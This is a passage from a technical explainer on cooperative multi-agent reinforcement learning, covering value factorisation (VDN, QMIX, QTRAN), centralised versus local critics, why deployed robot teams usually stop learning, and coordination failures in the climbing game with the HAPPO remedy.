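Because a sum is largest when each of its terms is largest, the team's joint action has the highest sum if every agent picks its own highest-scoring action. So the ten agents only need to compare a hundred individual scores.

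To train the networks, the program draws past episodes from a store called the replay buffer and adds up the scores of the actions the agents took. It compares the total with the target

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_i \max_{a'_i} Q_i^{-}(h'_i, a'_i)$$

where $r$ is the shared reward, primes mark the next step, and $Q_i^-$ is an older copy of agent $i$'s network that the program refreshes from time to time. The squared difference between total and target determines how every agent's weights change. Only the total has to match the returns, so a single agent's score does not predict a return by itself. VDN did much better in its first tests than agents learning separately from the team reward, and also better than a fully centralised learner.

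### Mixing the values: QMIX

*QMIX* (2018) starts from the observation that a sum is stricter than necessary. Agents can still choose separately if raising one agent's score never lowers the joint value:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) prove in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that if $Q_{tot}$ never falls when an agent's own value rises, the agents' separate best actions make up the joint action with the highest $Q_{tot}$. QMIX meets this condition by computing $Q_{tot}$ with a mixing network whose weights are never negative. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, generate those weights from the global state. This lets the state change the mixture in any way, whereas if the state went straight into the mixing network, $Q_{tot}$ could never fall as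 a state feature rose.

A monotonic mixture can represent some payoffs that a sum cannot. For example, suppose two agents earn 0 if both choose A, 1 if only one chooses B, and 8 if both choose B. No sum can reproduce these payoffs, because switching from A to B adds 1 if the partner plays A but 7 if the partner plays B. A monotonic mixture can, because B is the better choice whatever the partner does.

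In StarCraft tests by Rashid and colleagues, QMIX outperformed VDN, COMA and independent Q-learning. Removing parts of QMIX showed that it needed both the state and a nonlinear mixing network to do well consistently, which is fairly direct evidence that central information helped.

### A payoff matrix that defeats monotonic mixing

*QTRAN* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes a game that both methods fail. In a kitchen version, action A is lifting a heavy stockpot, which takes two robots, and B and C are harmless chores. If both robots lift, they earn 8 points. If only one lifts, the soup spills and they lose 12. If neither lifts, they earn nothing.

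| Stove robot ↓ / Pantry robot → | A (lift) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A (lift)** | 8 | −12 | −12 |
| **B** | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| **C** | −12 | 0 | 0 |

When the pantry robot lifts, the stove robot does better by lifting too, so a monotonic mixture requires the stove robot's score for A to be higher than its score for B. When the pantry robot does a chore, lifting is the worse choice, so A must score lower than B. The stove robot has only one score for A because it can't know what its partner is choosing at that moment, so no monotonic mixture can reproduce the table.

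Son and colleagues trained each method for 20,000 steps of random play, so that every cell came up often. Under VDN, the first agent's highest-scoring action was C and the second's was B. Under QMIX, they were B and C. Both pairs have a payoff of 0. With a random partner, lifting has an average payoff of −5.33 and a chore has one of −4, and VDN accordingly gave lifting the lowest score for both agents. QMIX estimated the value of each of the five combinations that include a lift at −8.08, close to their average payoff of −8.

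The robots could lift together without communicating if each one gave lifting its highest score. Son and colleagues call this the individual-global-max condition, which a task meets if there are individual scores whose separate maxima form the best joint action. Even a monotonic mixture could have led to the right action here. One that values the joint lift at 8 and every other joint action at −6 has a total squared error of 288 over the nine cells, against about 320 for the solution QMIX reached. The monotonic restriction made it impossible to represent the payoffs exactly, but the wrong choice also depended on which solution training reached.

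*Weighted QMIX* (2020) uses this freedom to give errors on promising joint actions more weight in the loss. Son and colleagues' QTRAN learns an unrestricted joint value as well as a sum of the agents' individual values. The sum, plus a correction, must equal the joint value at the agents' preferred joint action and must be at least the joint value at every other joint action. QTRAN solved the stockpot game and beat VDN and QMIX in a hunting task that punished predators for catching prey alone. With four predators and higher penalties, the VDN and QMIX agents learned to run away from the prey.

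QTRAN's greater expressive power did not make it better in general. Its exact conditions involve every joint action, so it enforces them only approximately. Rashid and colleagues report that it performed poorly on StarCraft. A later method, QPLEX, can in principle represent every value function that meets the individual-global-max condition, and Amato counts it among the best-performing CTDE methods.

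### Critics that receive every agent's actions: MADDPG and COMA

MADDPG is designed for continuous actions, such as how far to turn a wheel. Its actor $\mu_i$ outputs one exact action instead of a set of probabilities. The critic $Q(x, \mathbf{a})$ receives all the agents' actions along with central information $x$, which may be their joint observations or include the state. In a team with one shared critic, agent $i$ changes its actor weights $\theta_i$ in the direction

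$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\; \nabla_{a_i} Q(x, \mathbf{a})\big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}\Big]$$

where $J$ is the expected return. The second factor measures how the team's value would change if agent $i$ acted slightly differently and its partners did the same as before. The first factor translates that into a change of weights. The original method gives every agent its own critic, so that it also works for competitors with different rewards. MADDPG adds random noise to the actions for exploration and, unlike MAPPO, learns from a replay buffer.

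COMA calculates each agent's own advantage from a centralised critic:

$$A_i(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) = Q(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'_i} \pi_i(a'_i \mid h_i)\, Q(\mathbf{h}, a'_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i})$$

The sum is the average value over the actions available to agent $i$, and $\mathbf{a}_{-i}$ denotes the partners' actual actions. Suppose the stove robot chooses among its three actions at random. If both robots lift, the joint value is 8 and the average over the stove robot's actions is $(8 - 12 - 12)/3 = -5.33$, so lifting has an advantage of 13.33. If the stove robot lifts alone, the average is $(-12 + 0 + 0)/3 = -4$ and the advantage is −8.

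Amato writes that neither method is still in wide use, though the centralised critic they popularised is now standard.

### Whether a centralised critic improves cooperation

COMA's critic has the correct value for the joint lift, but training can still lead the robots away from it. If the pantry robot also acts at random, it lifts one time in three, and the stove robot's average advantage for lifting is

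$$\frac{13.33 - 8 - 8}{3} = -0.89$$

The average update therefore makes lifting less likely. Lifting is worthwhile only if the partner lifts more than 37.5% of the time, which is slightly more often than a random robot does. As each robot lifts less often, lifting becomes even less worthwhile for the other. This problem is called a shadowed equilibrium.

*Contrasting Centralized and Decentralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) points out that earlier work credited centralised critics with fostering cooperation and stabilising training, without proving or testing either claim. It proves that centralised and decentralised critics give the actors the same expected gradient when both use histories. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lyu, Baisero and colleagues, 2024) restates the proof and extends the analysis to critics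 that use the state.

The proof starts from the relation between the two kinds of critic. A local critic knows only agent $i$'s history and action, so its correct value is the average of the centralised values over everything the partners might have seen and done:

$$Q_i^\pi(h_i, a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a}) \mid h_i, a_i\big]$$

The superscript $\pi$ marks values under the current joint policy. A centralised critic multiplies the joint value by the gradient of the actor's log-probability, which depends only on $h_i$ and $a_i$. Averaging over the partners then gives the local value:

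$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{a})\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[Q_i^\pi(h_i, a_i)\, \nabla \log \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\big]$$

The local critic averages over the other agents' behaviour while learning its values, whereas the centralised method does this averaging when it updates the actor. In theory, a centralised critic is therefore no better at helping agents escape a suboptimal joint policy.

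Results from the Climb Game, a classic test of coordination, support this. The best joint action gives a reward of 11, but one agent's mistake can reduce the reward to −30. In 50 runs per method, agents trained with centralised or decentralised critics settled on a safe joint action with a reward of 5. A central controller, which chooses both actions at once, always found the best joint action.

### Higher variance and possible bias

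Individual updates can still differ greatly. When the partner acts at random, a local critic always assigns lifting the stockpot a value of −5.33, while a centralised critic assigns it 8 one time in three and −12 otherwise. The averages agree, but the centralised critic's updates are noisier. Lyu and colleagues prove that a centralised history-based critic never has lower gradient variance than a local one, provided both critics have learned their values exactly.

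Partners' observations add variance too. In the Guess Game, each of two agents sees a random bit and tries to match the bit the other one saw. They earn 10 if both succeed, −10 if both fail and 0 otherwise. An agent has no information about its partner's bit, so the local value is always 0. The centralised critic receives both bits, and its value is 10 a quarter of the time, −10 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, which gives a variance of 50.

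A critic that receives only the state gives the same value to every history that can lead to that state, although agents with different histories know different things and will act differently. In Dec-Tiger, two agents stand before two doors, one of which hides a tiger. Listening carries a 2-point penalty and correctly identifies the tiger's side 85% of the time. Once each agent has heard the tiger on the left twice, the probability that it is there is 0.999, and opening the right-hand door together earns an average of 19.93 points.

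The state includes only where the tiger is, not what the agents have heard. For one simple pair of policies, Lyu and colleagues calculate that a state-only critic assigns listening a value of −18.175 whichever side the tiger is on and however much evidence the agents have, so the value can't reflect how listening makes the next decision safer. They prove that leaving out what the agents have observed can bias the actor's gradient, so that training may not reach even a local optimum.

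Giving the critic both the state and the histories removes the bias, but this design has the highest variance of the three centralised designs in Lyu and colleagues' theoretical comparison. A state-dependent mixing network also avoids the bias because, as Amato explains, it uses the state in addition to the histories, and agents still choose actions by their local scores.

### Why centralised critics can still help

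All these proofs assume critics that have already learned the correct values. In training, the critic learns at the same time as the actors. This is harder for a local critic, because it must average over partners it can't observe, and the average shifts whenever they change their policies. A centralised critic in the stockpot game only has to learn nine fixed payoffs. States also tend to be more compact than histories, which makes their values easier to learn. A centralised critic therefore offers more accurate estimates than a local one, but noisier updates. The greater accuracy could explain MAPPO's lead over IPPO in five-player Hanabi, though that test did not measure the critics' accuracy.

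Lyu and colleagues compared the critics on a range of common benchmarks, mostly with 20 runs per method. Local and centralised history-based critics performed the same on most tasks, including StarCraft. The exceptions tended to favour local critics:

- In Dec-Tiger, agents with the centralised critic gave up listening and opened an agreed door at once. Agents with local critics did better.
- In Cleaner, a maze with two paths to cover, agents with the centralised critic both took the longer path instead of splitting up.
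- In Capture Target, where agents must catch a moving target at the same moment, the centralised critic fell behind when the grid grew from 6×6 to 12×12.

State-only critics performed better than their theoretical bias would suggest. COMA with a state-only critic performed best in most of the StarCraft scenarios, where an agent rarely needs to remember anything and the bias is small. In Move Box, two agents can push a box to a near target for 10 points or a far one for 100. Agents trained with either of the history-based critics chose the near target, while those trained with the state-only critic chose the far one. Lyu and colleagues suggest that the bias happened to push the agents out of a local optimum, which is not a reliable effect.

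Critics that used both state and histories usually did best on the more complicated or less observable tasks, and had a clear advantage in Predator and Prey. Lyu and colleagues recommend them as the default for an unfamiliar task, and local critics where no simulator is available for central training. In popular benchmarks, agents can observe nearly everything that matters, so the critics' similar scores there are weaker evidence about tasks in which agents must gather and remember information.

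### What stays on each agent

When training ends, each agent keeps only what it needs to turn its own observations into actions. The rest depends on the method.

| Method | What each agent keeps | What stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| VDN | Its value network | The summed loss, older network copies, replay buffer |
| QMIX | Its value network | Mixing network, hypernetworks, older network copies, replay buffer |
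| MADDPG | Its actor | Critic, older copies of actor and critic, replay buffer, exploration noise |
| COMA | Its actor | Critic and the comparison with alternative actions |
| MAPPO | Its actor | Critic, running statistics for normalising returns, the last batch |

An agent with a recurrent network also keeps its local memory. Each agent that shared a network in training carries a copy of it, along with its own ID number if the network uses one.

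With every method, the deployed agents lose access to the global state and to their partners' observations. They also run without the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight changes, and without any running averages it keeps. Central information now affects the agents only through the weights it helped to set.

Rashid and colleagues write that the mixing network "may be discarded" after training, and Lyu and colleagues say the same of the critic. Developers can archive both, along with the data, but the agents can act without them.

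The agents also keep no measure of how well the team is doing, which matters for further learning. A MAPPO actor outputs only action probabilities. A QMIX agent still computes a score for each of its actions, but these scores only rank the actions. Estimating the team's return from them also requires the mixing network, the global state and the other agents' scores.

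## Why learning stops when the team is deployed

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) write in *CoWork-X* that MAPPO can learn effective joint strategies but "typically yields fixed policies", which do not support continual self-improvement or adaptation to partners whose behaviour changes over time (non-stationary partners). They make this claim in their review of earlier work, and their experiments don't test it. They compare their own system, in which a language model edits the agents' skills between games, only with other methods built on language models.

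A team whose weights never change cannot improve by learning, but it may still adapt to a partner through its agents' memory. Whether the training method prevents self-improvement depends on whether it requires the weights to stay fixed after deployment or they are fixed for some other reason.

Nothing in MAPPO's training loop requires learning to stop at deployment. In the pseudocode by Yu and colleagues, the loop ends after a set number of steps, whether or not the team has finished learning. On the StarCraft map 3s5z_vs_3s6z, MAPPO had not converged after ten million steps, so they ran it for 40 million. The same loop could run on data from a team working in a real kitchen.

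The usual description of CTDE comes closer to explaining why learning stops. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, calls it the only one of the three regimes that requires a separate training phase. But that requirement does not rule out more training after deployment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes CTDE as "a design principle" rather than one algorithm. Decentralised execution restricts the information an agent may use to choose an action, but not how a learning algorithm may later use the record of that action.

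### What one more update requires

Suppose the owner of the two kitchen robots wants MAPPO to keep training them after they move from the simulator to a real kitchen. Each update needs a team reward, an input for the critic, fresh data from both robots, some random exploration, and a computer that calculates new weights and sends them out. All of this was easy to provide in the simulator.

A line of code in the simulator adds 20 points for every soup, but in a real kitchen someone has to install a way of counting soups. Measuring success on real equipment is sometimes feasible. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, trained a robot arm and its gripper as two agents with a shared critic, directly on the physical machine. An image classifier or a person judged whether each attempt had succeeded. In other settings, less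 feedback is available. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, which argues that deployed agents should keep learning, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner. Instruments can score everything it does in the factory, but feedback in a home is sporadic. They also warn that a worn sensor can corrupt the learning signal.

The critic's global state came from the simulator's memory, and no sensor in the real kitchen measures all of it. The reason *TANDEM* (2026) gives for removing the critic is that a deployed system should not rely on global information that may be unavailable. How much the team loses depends on what the critic received. In the particle-world tasks, Yu and colleagues built the critic's input by joining the agents' own observations, which deployed agents could transmit. In Hanabi, the critic also received the player's own cards, which are hidden during play, but the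 record of a finished game can include them in time for an update. IPPO avoids the problem because its critic is local.

A change in team size causes a different problem. *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (2026), a study of local electricity markets, points out that a centralised critic typically has a fixed input length that depends on the number of agents. When a household joins or leaves the market, the input no longer fits the trained network. The actors can still act, but they can't learn from that critic.

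MAPPO also needs recent experience from every agent, because it is an on-policy method and old logs are of little use to it. For each step, the learner needs both robots' observations and actions, recorded at the same time and under the same version of the policy. The people the data describes may also object to pooling it. *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* treats central training as often infeasible in private homes, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) raises the same concern about transport. If each robot instead learned alone from its own data, the two robots' updates could conflict.

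An owner may not want random exploration in a working kitchen, but if the robots always take their most probable action, the batch contains no evidence about the alternatives. Random exploration is also an inefficient way to discover joint improvements. For example, the stockpot spills if only one robot lifts it. If each robot independently tries lifting on one step in ten, they lift together on 1% of steps and one lifts alone on 18%, so they spill the soup 18 times for every successful lift.

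*Hybrid Offline-Online Multi-Agent Decision Transformers for Wireless Resource Management* (2026) describes the same difficulty in wireless networks, where better performance often requires several neighbours to change their behaviour together. Its method therefore makes a group of neighbours explore at the same time, each holding its trial action for several time slots.

Computing power is the easiest input to find. Yu and colleagues ran their experiments on a desktop machine with one graphics card, and Li and colleagues also used only one. The connection can be harder to arrange, because the learner has to receive experience and send new weights to every agent. In Li and colleagues' system, actors on a local computer control the robot and periodically fetch the latest weights from a remote workstation, which trains the networks.

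The owner also needs the critic that normally stays behind. A replacement starts with arbitrary estimates. In the earlier handover example, a trained critic produced a one-step error of +1.95. If a new critic happened to value the kitchen at 5 before the handover and 1 after it, the same 1-point reward would give an error of

$$1 + 0.99 \times 1 - 5 = -3.01$$

and, going by that error, MAPPO would make the same useful handover less likely. The wireless study warns that an untrained critic can destabilise a capable policy. Developers can reduce this risk by archiving the critic, or by training a new one on recorded play before it influences the actors.

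### Three robots that kept learning

*COHORT* (Anwar, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) arranged all of these inputs for a team of three physical robots, two on wheels and one on legs, and kept updating the team with MAPPO while it worked. The robots run large image-recognition models intended for search and rescue. They split the computation into stages and bid for each one, using the learned policy to set their bids. The lowest bidder runs that stage, for itself or for another robot.

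Training began offline, with a shared actor learning to imitate an existing bidding rule from the real robots' logs. The actor then trained further on the same logs, with more weight on decisions that had turned out well. The critic also learned from the logs, so its estimates were not arbitrary when the online stage began. The online stage used MAPPO's clipped objective with $\epsilon = 0.2$, made two passes over each batch, and updated the weights after every 32 completed runs of an image-recognition model.

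The reward was calculated from the robots' own measurements, as the frame rate minus penalties for missed deadlines and energy use. The critic's input combined the three robots' observations, with zeros in place of any unavailable robot's, so its length stayed the same when a robot dropped out. Learning used these combined observations, but execution stayed decentralised because each robot set its bids from its own observation.

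The mean reward rose on all three robots during the online stage. The table shows how often each robot met both its frame-rate and delay targets, compared with the better of two non-learning schedulers.

| Robot | MAPPO with online updates | Best scheduler without learning |
|---|---|---|
| Husky | 54.0% | 30.1% |
| Jackal | 41.5% | 19.9% |
| Spot | 33.2% | 22.0% |

Neither of those schedulers was the offline policy with its weights frozen, so the table doesn't isolate the benefit of learning during use. The rising reward is better evidence of that benefit. The task also suited online learning unusually well, because the robots could measure their own reward and shared a network, and a bad bid led to a late result or wasted battery charge rather than a collision.

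Other trained teams have gained from further updates. *TeamFlowRL* (2026) started with policies learned from recorded play and continued training them through interaction. Performance rose in all 51 configurations, six of which were robot tasks. The better the recorded play, the smaller the gain (correlation −0.98), so there is less reason to keep training a team that is already close to the best achievable result.

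### What the data would cost

Even with every input in place, learning in real time can take too long. The table shows how long Yu and colleagues' step budgets would take if a team acted day and night, without pausing for repairs or to reset the task.

| Training budget | One team, 1 step a second | One team, 10 steps a second | 1,000 teams, 1 step a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 10 million steps | 116 days | 12 days | 2.8 hours |
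| Football, 50 million steps | 579 days | 58 days | 14 hours |
| Hanabi, 10 billion steps | 317 years | 32 years | 116 days |

The football figure applies to the two scenarios with the longest training, and the others had half as many steps. The Hanabi figure is an upper limit. All of these budgets are for teams that start with random weights. A trained team might need far fewer steps to adjust to a new kitchen, but it might still need many. *MA-FPPO* (2026) allowed 50 million steps of online training for policies that had already learned from recorded data, which would take about 19 months at one step a second.

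Li and colleagues needed far fewer steps. Their robot trained for about two and a half hours at ten steps a second, which is at most 90,000 steps. It then placed a tennis ball correctly in 80% of attempts and a banana in 90%, but a metal pot in only 55%. Instead of MAPPO, they used an off-policy method that stored and reused its data. Half of each training sample came from earlier demonstrations, and a person took over when the robot did badly. The tasks also differ too much from StarCraft for a direct comparison of step counts.

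A fleet of robots would collect each batch faster. At one step per second, a thousand kitchens would fill MAPPO's StarCraft batch of 3,200 steps in just over three seconds. Every robot would then need new weights before collecting the next batch. Larger batches would make these updates less frequent, but the extra data would add little beyond the critical batch size. The kitchens would also have to present similar tasks, because experience with a cook who leaves bowls on the left is a poor guide for a robot whose cook leaves them on the right.

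Simulators avoid the wait by running many copies of a task faster than real time. They can also keep training a deployed team's policy, but the team then learns from the simulator's version of the task. If the real burner has weakened or a new cook has arrived, someone has to notice the change and add it to the simulator. Behdin and colleagues list friction, wear, lighting and sensor delays among the details simulators often get wrong.

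### The case for leaving a working policy alone

Exploration that is harmless in a simulator can damage equipment or injure people in the real world. Anwar and colleagues began with imitation to avoid the safety risks and severe battery drain of early exploration on physical robots. Li and colleagues had a person correct the robot and reset the objects by hand. Depending on the task, their robots needed the equivalent of 69 to 115 episodes of human control.

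When the partner is human, a mistake can also end the learning. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses health apps that learn when to send a person a prompt. Too many badly chosen prompts can burden users until they remove the app, and then no more data arrives. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that, without resets, an action can have irreversible consequences. In a simulation, by contrast, a robot that ruins the only stockpot gets another in the next episode.

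Learning also makes test results go out of date. At one step a second, a single kitchen fills a 3,200-step batch every 53 minutes, so MAPPO would produce 27 new policies a day. The owner would learn less about the evening's policy from a safety test of the morning's. Even with clipping, ten updates that each raise an action's probability by a fifth can take it from 0.01 to about 0.06.

Under *Recital 128* of the EU's AI Act, a high-risk system counts as new and should be assessed again after any change that may affect its compliance. Changes the system makes by learning in use are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and the original assessment covered them. A MAPPO team could in principle qualify for this exemption, but its provider would have to say beforehand what the learning may change, and nobody can predict the new weights.

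Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy isn't automatically safer, because its tests also go out of date when the world changes, and it then either degrades or needs human intervention. They recommend constant monitoring and a fallback policy for when a learning policy behaves badly. Their reply is strongest where conditions change quickly. In a stable kitchen, a frozen policy keeps the behaviour its owner tested, whereas a learning policy can get worse even if nothing around it has changed.

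### Train, then fix

Freezing policies is common throughout reinforcement learning. Behdin and colleagues call the practice "train-then-fix", in which developers train a policy, freeze it at deployment, and retrain it once its performance has fallen too far. Their earliest example is TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s that learned by playing against itself and stayed fixed in competition. Policies were also fixed when AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and GT Sophy outraced professional Gran Turismo drivers. Outside games, fixed policies have steered stratospheric balloons and controlled fusion reactors.

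Behdin and colleagues believe these policies succeeded because the task stayed the same, a simulator reproduced it accurately, or the deployment was too brief or limited for serious changes to appear. Gazi and colleagues explain the Gran Turismo result similarly. GT Sophy trained against varied opponents in a highly realistic simulator, and although opponents differed from race to race, the rules and physics hardly changed.

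Longer deployments are more exposed to change. Behdin and colleagues identify four sources of it, which the kitchen can illustrate.

- *The agents' own actions.* The robots serve soup so quickly that more customers order it, and the kitchen becomes busier than any in training.
- *The environment.* The burner weakens with age, or winter changes what people order.
- *The goals.* The owner decides that wasting less food matters more than serving more soup, so the old reward no longer describes the task.
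- *New situations.* A fire alarm goes off, and nothing in training resembled it.

Changing partners also belong on this list. A cook who slowly develops new habits changes the robots' environment, and if the cook is responding to the robots, that change is also an effect of their actions. Meinert and colleagues add that an agent that meets new partners has to adapt to them without forgetting the ways of coordinating it learned with earlier ones.

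Behdin and colleagues limit their argument for continued learning to what they call measurable deployment, where the task is too complex for the agent to master with its available resources and a trustworthy reward keeps arriving. They give a checkers program that has provably solved the game as an exception, because further learning could not raise its win rate. They also accept that an agent with no reward has nothing to learn from.

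Under those conditions, they argue, the best agent never stops learning, because no fixed policy it can reach is optimal and it can use the reward to find where its policy falls short. In their demonstration, a simulated pendulum's joint gradually rusts. The fixed policy eventually fails, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance. They also cite two commercial systems that learn in use, Cursor's code completion and Lyft's matching of drivers to riders. This argument compares agents only by performance, but an owner also has to pay for exploration, monitoring and repeated testing. It also doesn't establish how much of the change a policy with fixed weights and a good memory could handle. Behdin and colleagues call the corresponding question about in-context learning unresolved.

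Periodic retraining is a middle option between constant learning and permanently fixed policies. Behdin and colleagues accept it as a form of adaptation, though they object that people usually decide when and how it happens. Gazi and colleagues treat analysis between deployments as a normal part of improving a system. For a CTDE team, developers would repeat the centralised training phase. For example, the robots could work for a month with fixed weights, and the developers would then retrain them together and send out the updated policies. MAPPO can't learn directly from a month of old logs, but developers could use them to correct the simulator or, as Anwar and colleagues did, to train the policy by another method first.

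Only one of the six systems in Behdin and colleagues' list, OpenAI Five, controls a cooperating team, so CTDE cannot be the general reason developers freeze policies. CTDE allows later updates but makes them harder to arrange, because they rely on a shared reward, pooled data and a critic. Deployment usually removes these, along with the simulator that made exploration easy. Lin and colleagues' "typically" is a fair description of how people use MAPPO. But Anwar and colleagues' robots kept the resources needed for updates, and their policy continued to change.

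## Why deployed agents cannot easily improve one at a time

Anwar and colleagues' robots pooled their observations and trained one shared network. Suppose the two kitchen robots can't do that, but each has a reliable count of the soups served, a record of its own work and its own learning algorithm. Each robot could then change its policy whenever the change seemed to raise the team's reward. This can fail even in games small enough to work out by hand. Neither robot may be able to raise the reward by changing its policy alone, even though the pair could do so by changing together. Or each may find a change that would raise the reward if the other robot's policy stayed the same, but the reward falls when both change at once.

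### A team that settles for 7

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the climbing game. Agents A and B each choose one of three actions without seeing the other's choice, and both receive the same payoff, given in the table.

| A ↓ / B → | b0 | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a0** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **a1** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
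| **a2** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

In the kitchen, a1 and b1 might be the robots' usual way of passing a hot pot, and a0 and b0 a faster way. If one robot uses the usual way and the other uses the faster way, the pot falls.

Suppose the team has settled on a1 and b1, for a payoff of 7. If A changes its action alone, the payoff drops to −30 or 6. If B changes alone, it drops to −30 or 0. The payoff would rise to 11 if A switched to a0 and B switched to b0 together, but neither robot can make that change by itself.

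Game theorists call such a joint policy a Nash equilibrium. In a team with one shared reward, the joint policy $\pi^*$ is a Nash equilibrium if

$$J(\pi^*) \ge J(\pi_i, \pi^*_{-i}) \quad \text{for every agent } i \text{ and every policy } \pi_i$$

where $J$ is the expected return and $\pi^*_{-i}$ stands for the policies of agent $i$'s partners, which stay the same. The best joint policy always meets this condition, but worse ones can meet it too. *Pareto Actor-Critic for Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) counts two equilibria of the climbing game in which each agent sticks to a single action. They are the outcomes worth 11 and 7.

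Learners tend to miss the better outcome for the same reason as in the stockpot game. Lyu and colleagues calculate that, against a partner acting at random, agent A's average payoffs are −6.33 for a0, −7.67 for a1 and 3.67 for a2. A's safest action is therefore a2, and agent B's is b2, so the pair begins at 5. Claus and Boutilier's agents then improved one step at a time. B discovered that b1 yields 6 against a2, and A later discovered that a1 yields 7 against b1, where the pair stayed.

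Knowing the payoffs didn't help much. Some of Claus and Boutilier's agents learned a value for every joint action, so they could learn that a0 and b0 together yield 11, but they still chose the best response to what their partner usually did. If B plays only b0 and b1, a0 is A's best action only when B plays b0 more than 77% of the time. A robot that tries to switch first loses 37 points each time its partner doesn't match it, which is more than the better outcome would gain in nine steps.

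Claus and Boutilier also tried optimistic agents, which rate an action partly by the payoff it would give if the partner responded perfectly. In a related game, agents using either of two such rules reached a best outcome every time. Those agents were still learning from scratch, however, and a settled team is harder to shift to a better outcome. For example, one of the rules averages an action's best possible payoff with its expected payoff. If A is sure that B will play b1, that rule gives a0 a score of $(11 - 30)/2 = -9.5$ and a1 a score of 7.

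The game remains a standard test, and *QSIM* (2026) uses it, among other papers. In *Backpropagation Through Agents* (2024), the baselines stopped at a local optimum, and only a method that models how one agent's action depends on another's found the best joint action.

### Two improvements that make the team worse

In the climbing game, agents can get stuck at a poor joint policy because neither can improve the result by changing its own policy alone. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give a different example, in which either agent can improve but both shouldn't do so at the same time.

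Suppose the two robots carry a tray. Robot $i$ chooses a number $a_i$, positive to push towards the counter and negative to push towards the stove. The reward is the product $a_1 a_2$, so the team gains when both push the same way. Each robot draws its number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and learning changes only the mean. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25. Because the robots draw independently, the expected reward is the product of the means, which starts at −0.0625.

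Each update can change a policy only by a limited amount. Kuba and colleagues measure the change by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different. Here it equals half the squared change in the mean, so their limit of 0.5 lets the mean move by at most 1.

The first robot sees that its partner tends towards the counter, so it moves its own mean up to 0.75. The second sees that its partner tends towards the stove, so it moves its own mean down to −0.75. Each calculation is correct as long as the other robot does not change its mean.

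| Who updates | New means | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither robot | −0.25 and 0.25 | −0.0625 |
| First robot only | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Second robot only | −0.25 and −0.75 | 0.1875 |
| Both at once | 0.75 and −0.75 | −0.5625 |
| First robot, then second | 0.75 and 1.25 | 0.9375 |

When both robots update at once, they swap directions and push against each other harder than before. If they take turns, the second robot responds to its partner's new mean of 0.75, so it moves up instead of down.

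Multiplying out the new reward shows where the loss comes from. If the means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ change by $d_1$ and $d_2$, the expected reward becomes

$$(\mu_1 + d_1)(\mu_2 + d_2) = \mu_1\mu_2 + d_1\mu_2 + d_2\mu_1 + d_1 d_2$$

The two middle terms are the gains that the robots calculated separately, 0.25 each. Neither robot's calculation includes the last term, which is −1.

That term shrinks faster than the others as the steps get shorter. If both robots move by $s$ in their preferred directions, the reward changes by $0.5s - s^2$, which is a gain for any step shorter than 0.5. Simultaneous updates are therefore not always harmful, which is consistent with the advice to keep MAPPO's clipping range narrow. But short equal steps bring both means towards 0. When both means are 0, the expected reward is 0 and neither robot can raise it alone, although random variation in the data would probably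 move them away from that point eventually.

### Splitting an advantage into turns

Kuba and colleagues' remedy rests on a result they call the multi-agent advantage decomposition lemma. Put the agents in any order and let $Q_{1:m}$ be the expected return when the first $m$ agents take given actions and the rest follow their current policies. The contribution of agent $m$ is the difference its action makes once the earlier agents' actions are known:

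$$A_m(s, a_{1:m-1}, a_m) = Q_{1:m}(s, a_{1:m}) - Q_{1:m-1}(s, a_{1:m-1})$$

Adding these differences for all $n$ agents cancels everything except the final and the initial value, which leaves the advantage of the whole joint action:

$$A(s, \mathbf{a}) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} A_m(s, a_{1:m-1}, a_m)$$

The lemma holds in every cooperative game of this kind, whereas VDN and QMIX require the joint value to have a particular form. It also suggests a way to find improvements. If the agents make changes in turn, and each change contributes positively given the earlier ones, the total must be positive.

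The climbing game shows the limit of this method. For a team settled on a1 and b1, switching to a0 and b0 has a joint advantage of $11 - 7 = 4$. If A switches first, A's contribution is $-30 - 7 = -37$ and B's is $11 - (-30) = 41$. These sum to 4, but A would have to accept a loss of 37 before B switched, so agents that accept only gains stay at the payoff of 7.

### HATRPO and HAPPO

In the theoretical version of the scheme, each agent maximises its expected contribution minus a penalty for changing its policy. An agent can always score 0 by keeping its policy, so no turn can make the total negative. Kuba and colleagues prove that the expected return never falls from one round to the next. If the agents update in a random order, and every order has some chance of being drawn, the joint policies also approach Nash equilibria.

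The penalty is too strict for practical use. It multiplies the largest KL divergence in any state by

$$C = \frac{4\gamma \max|A|}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

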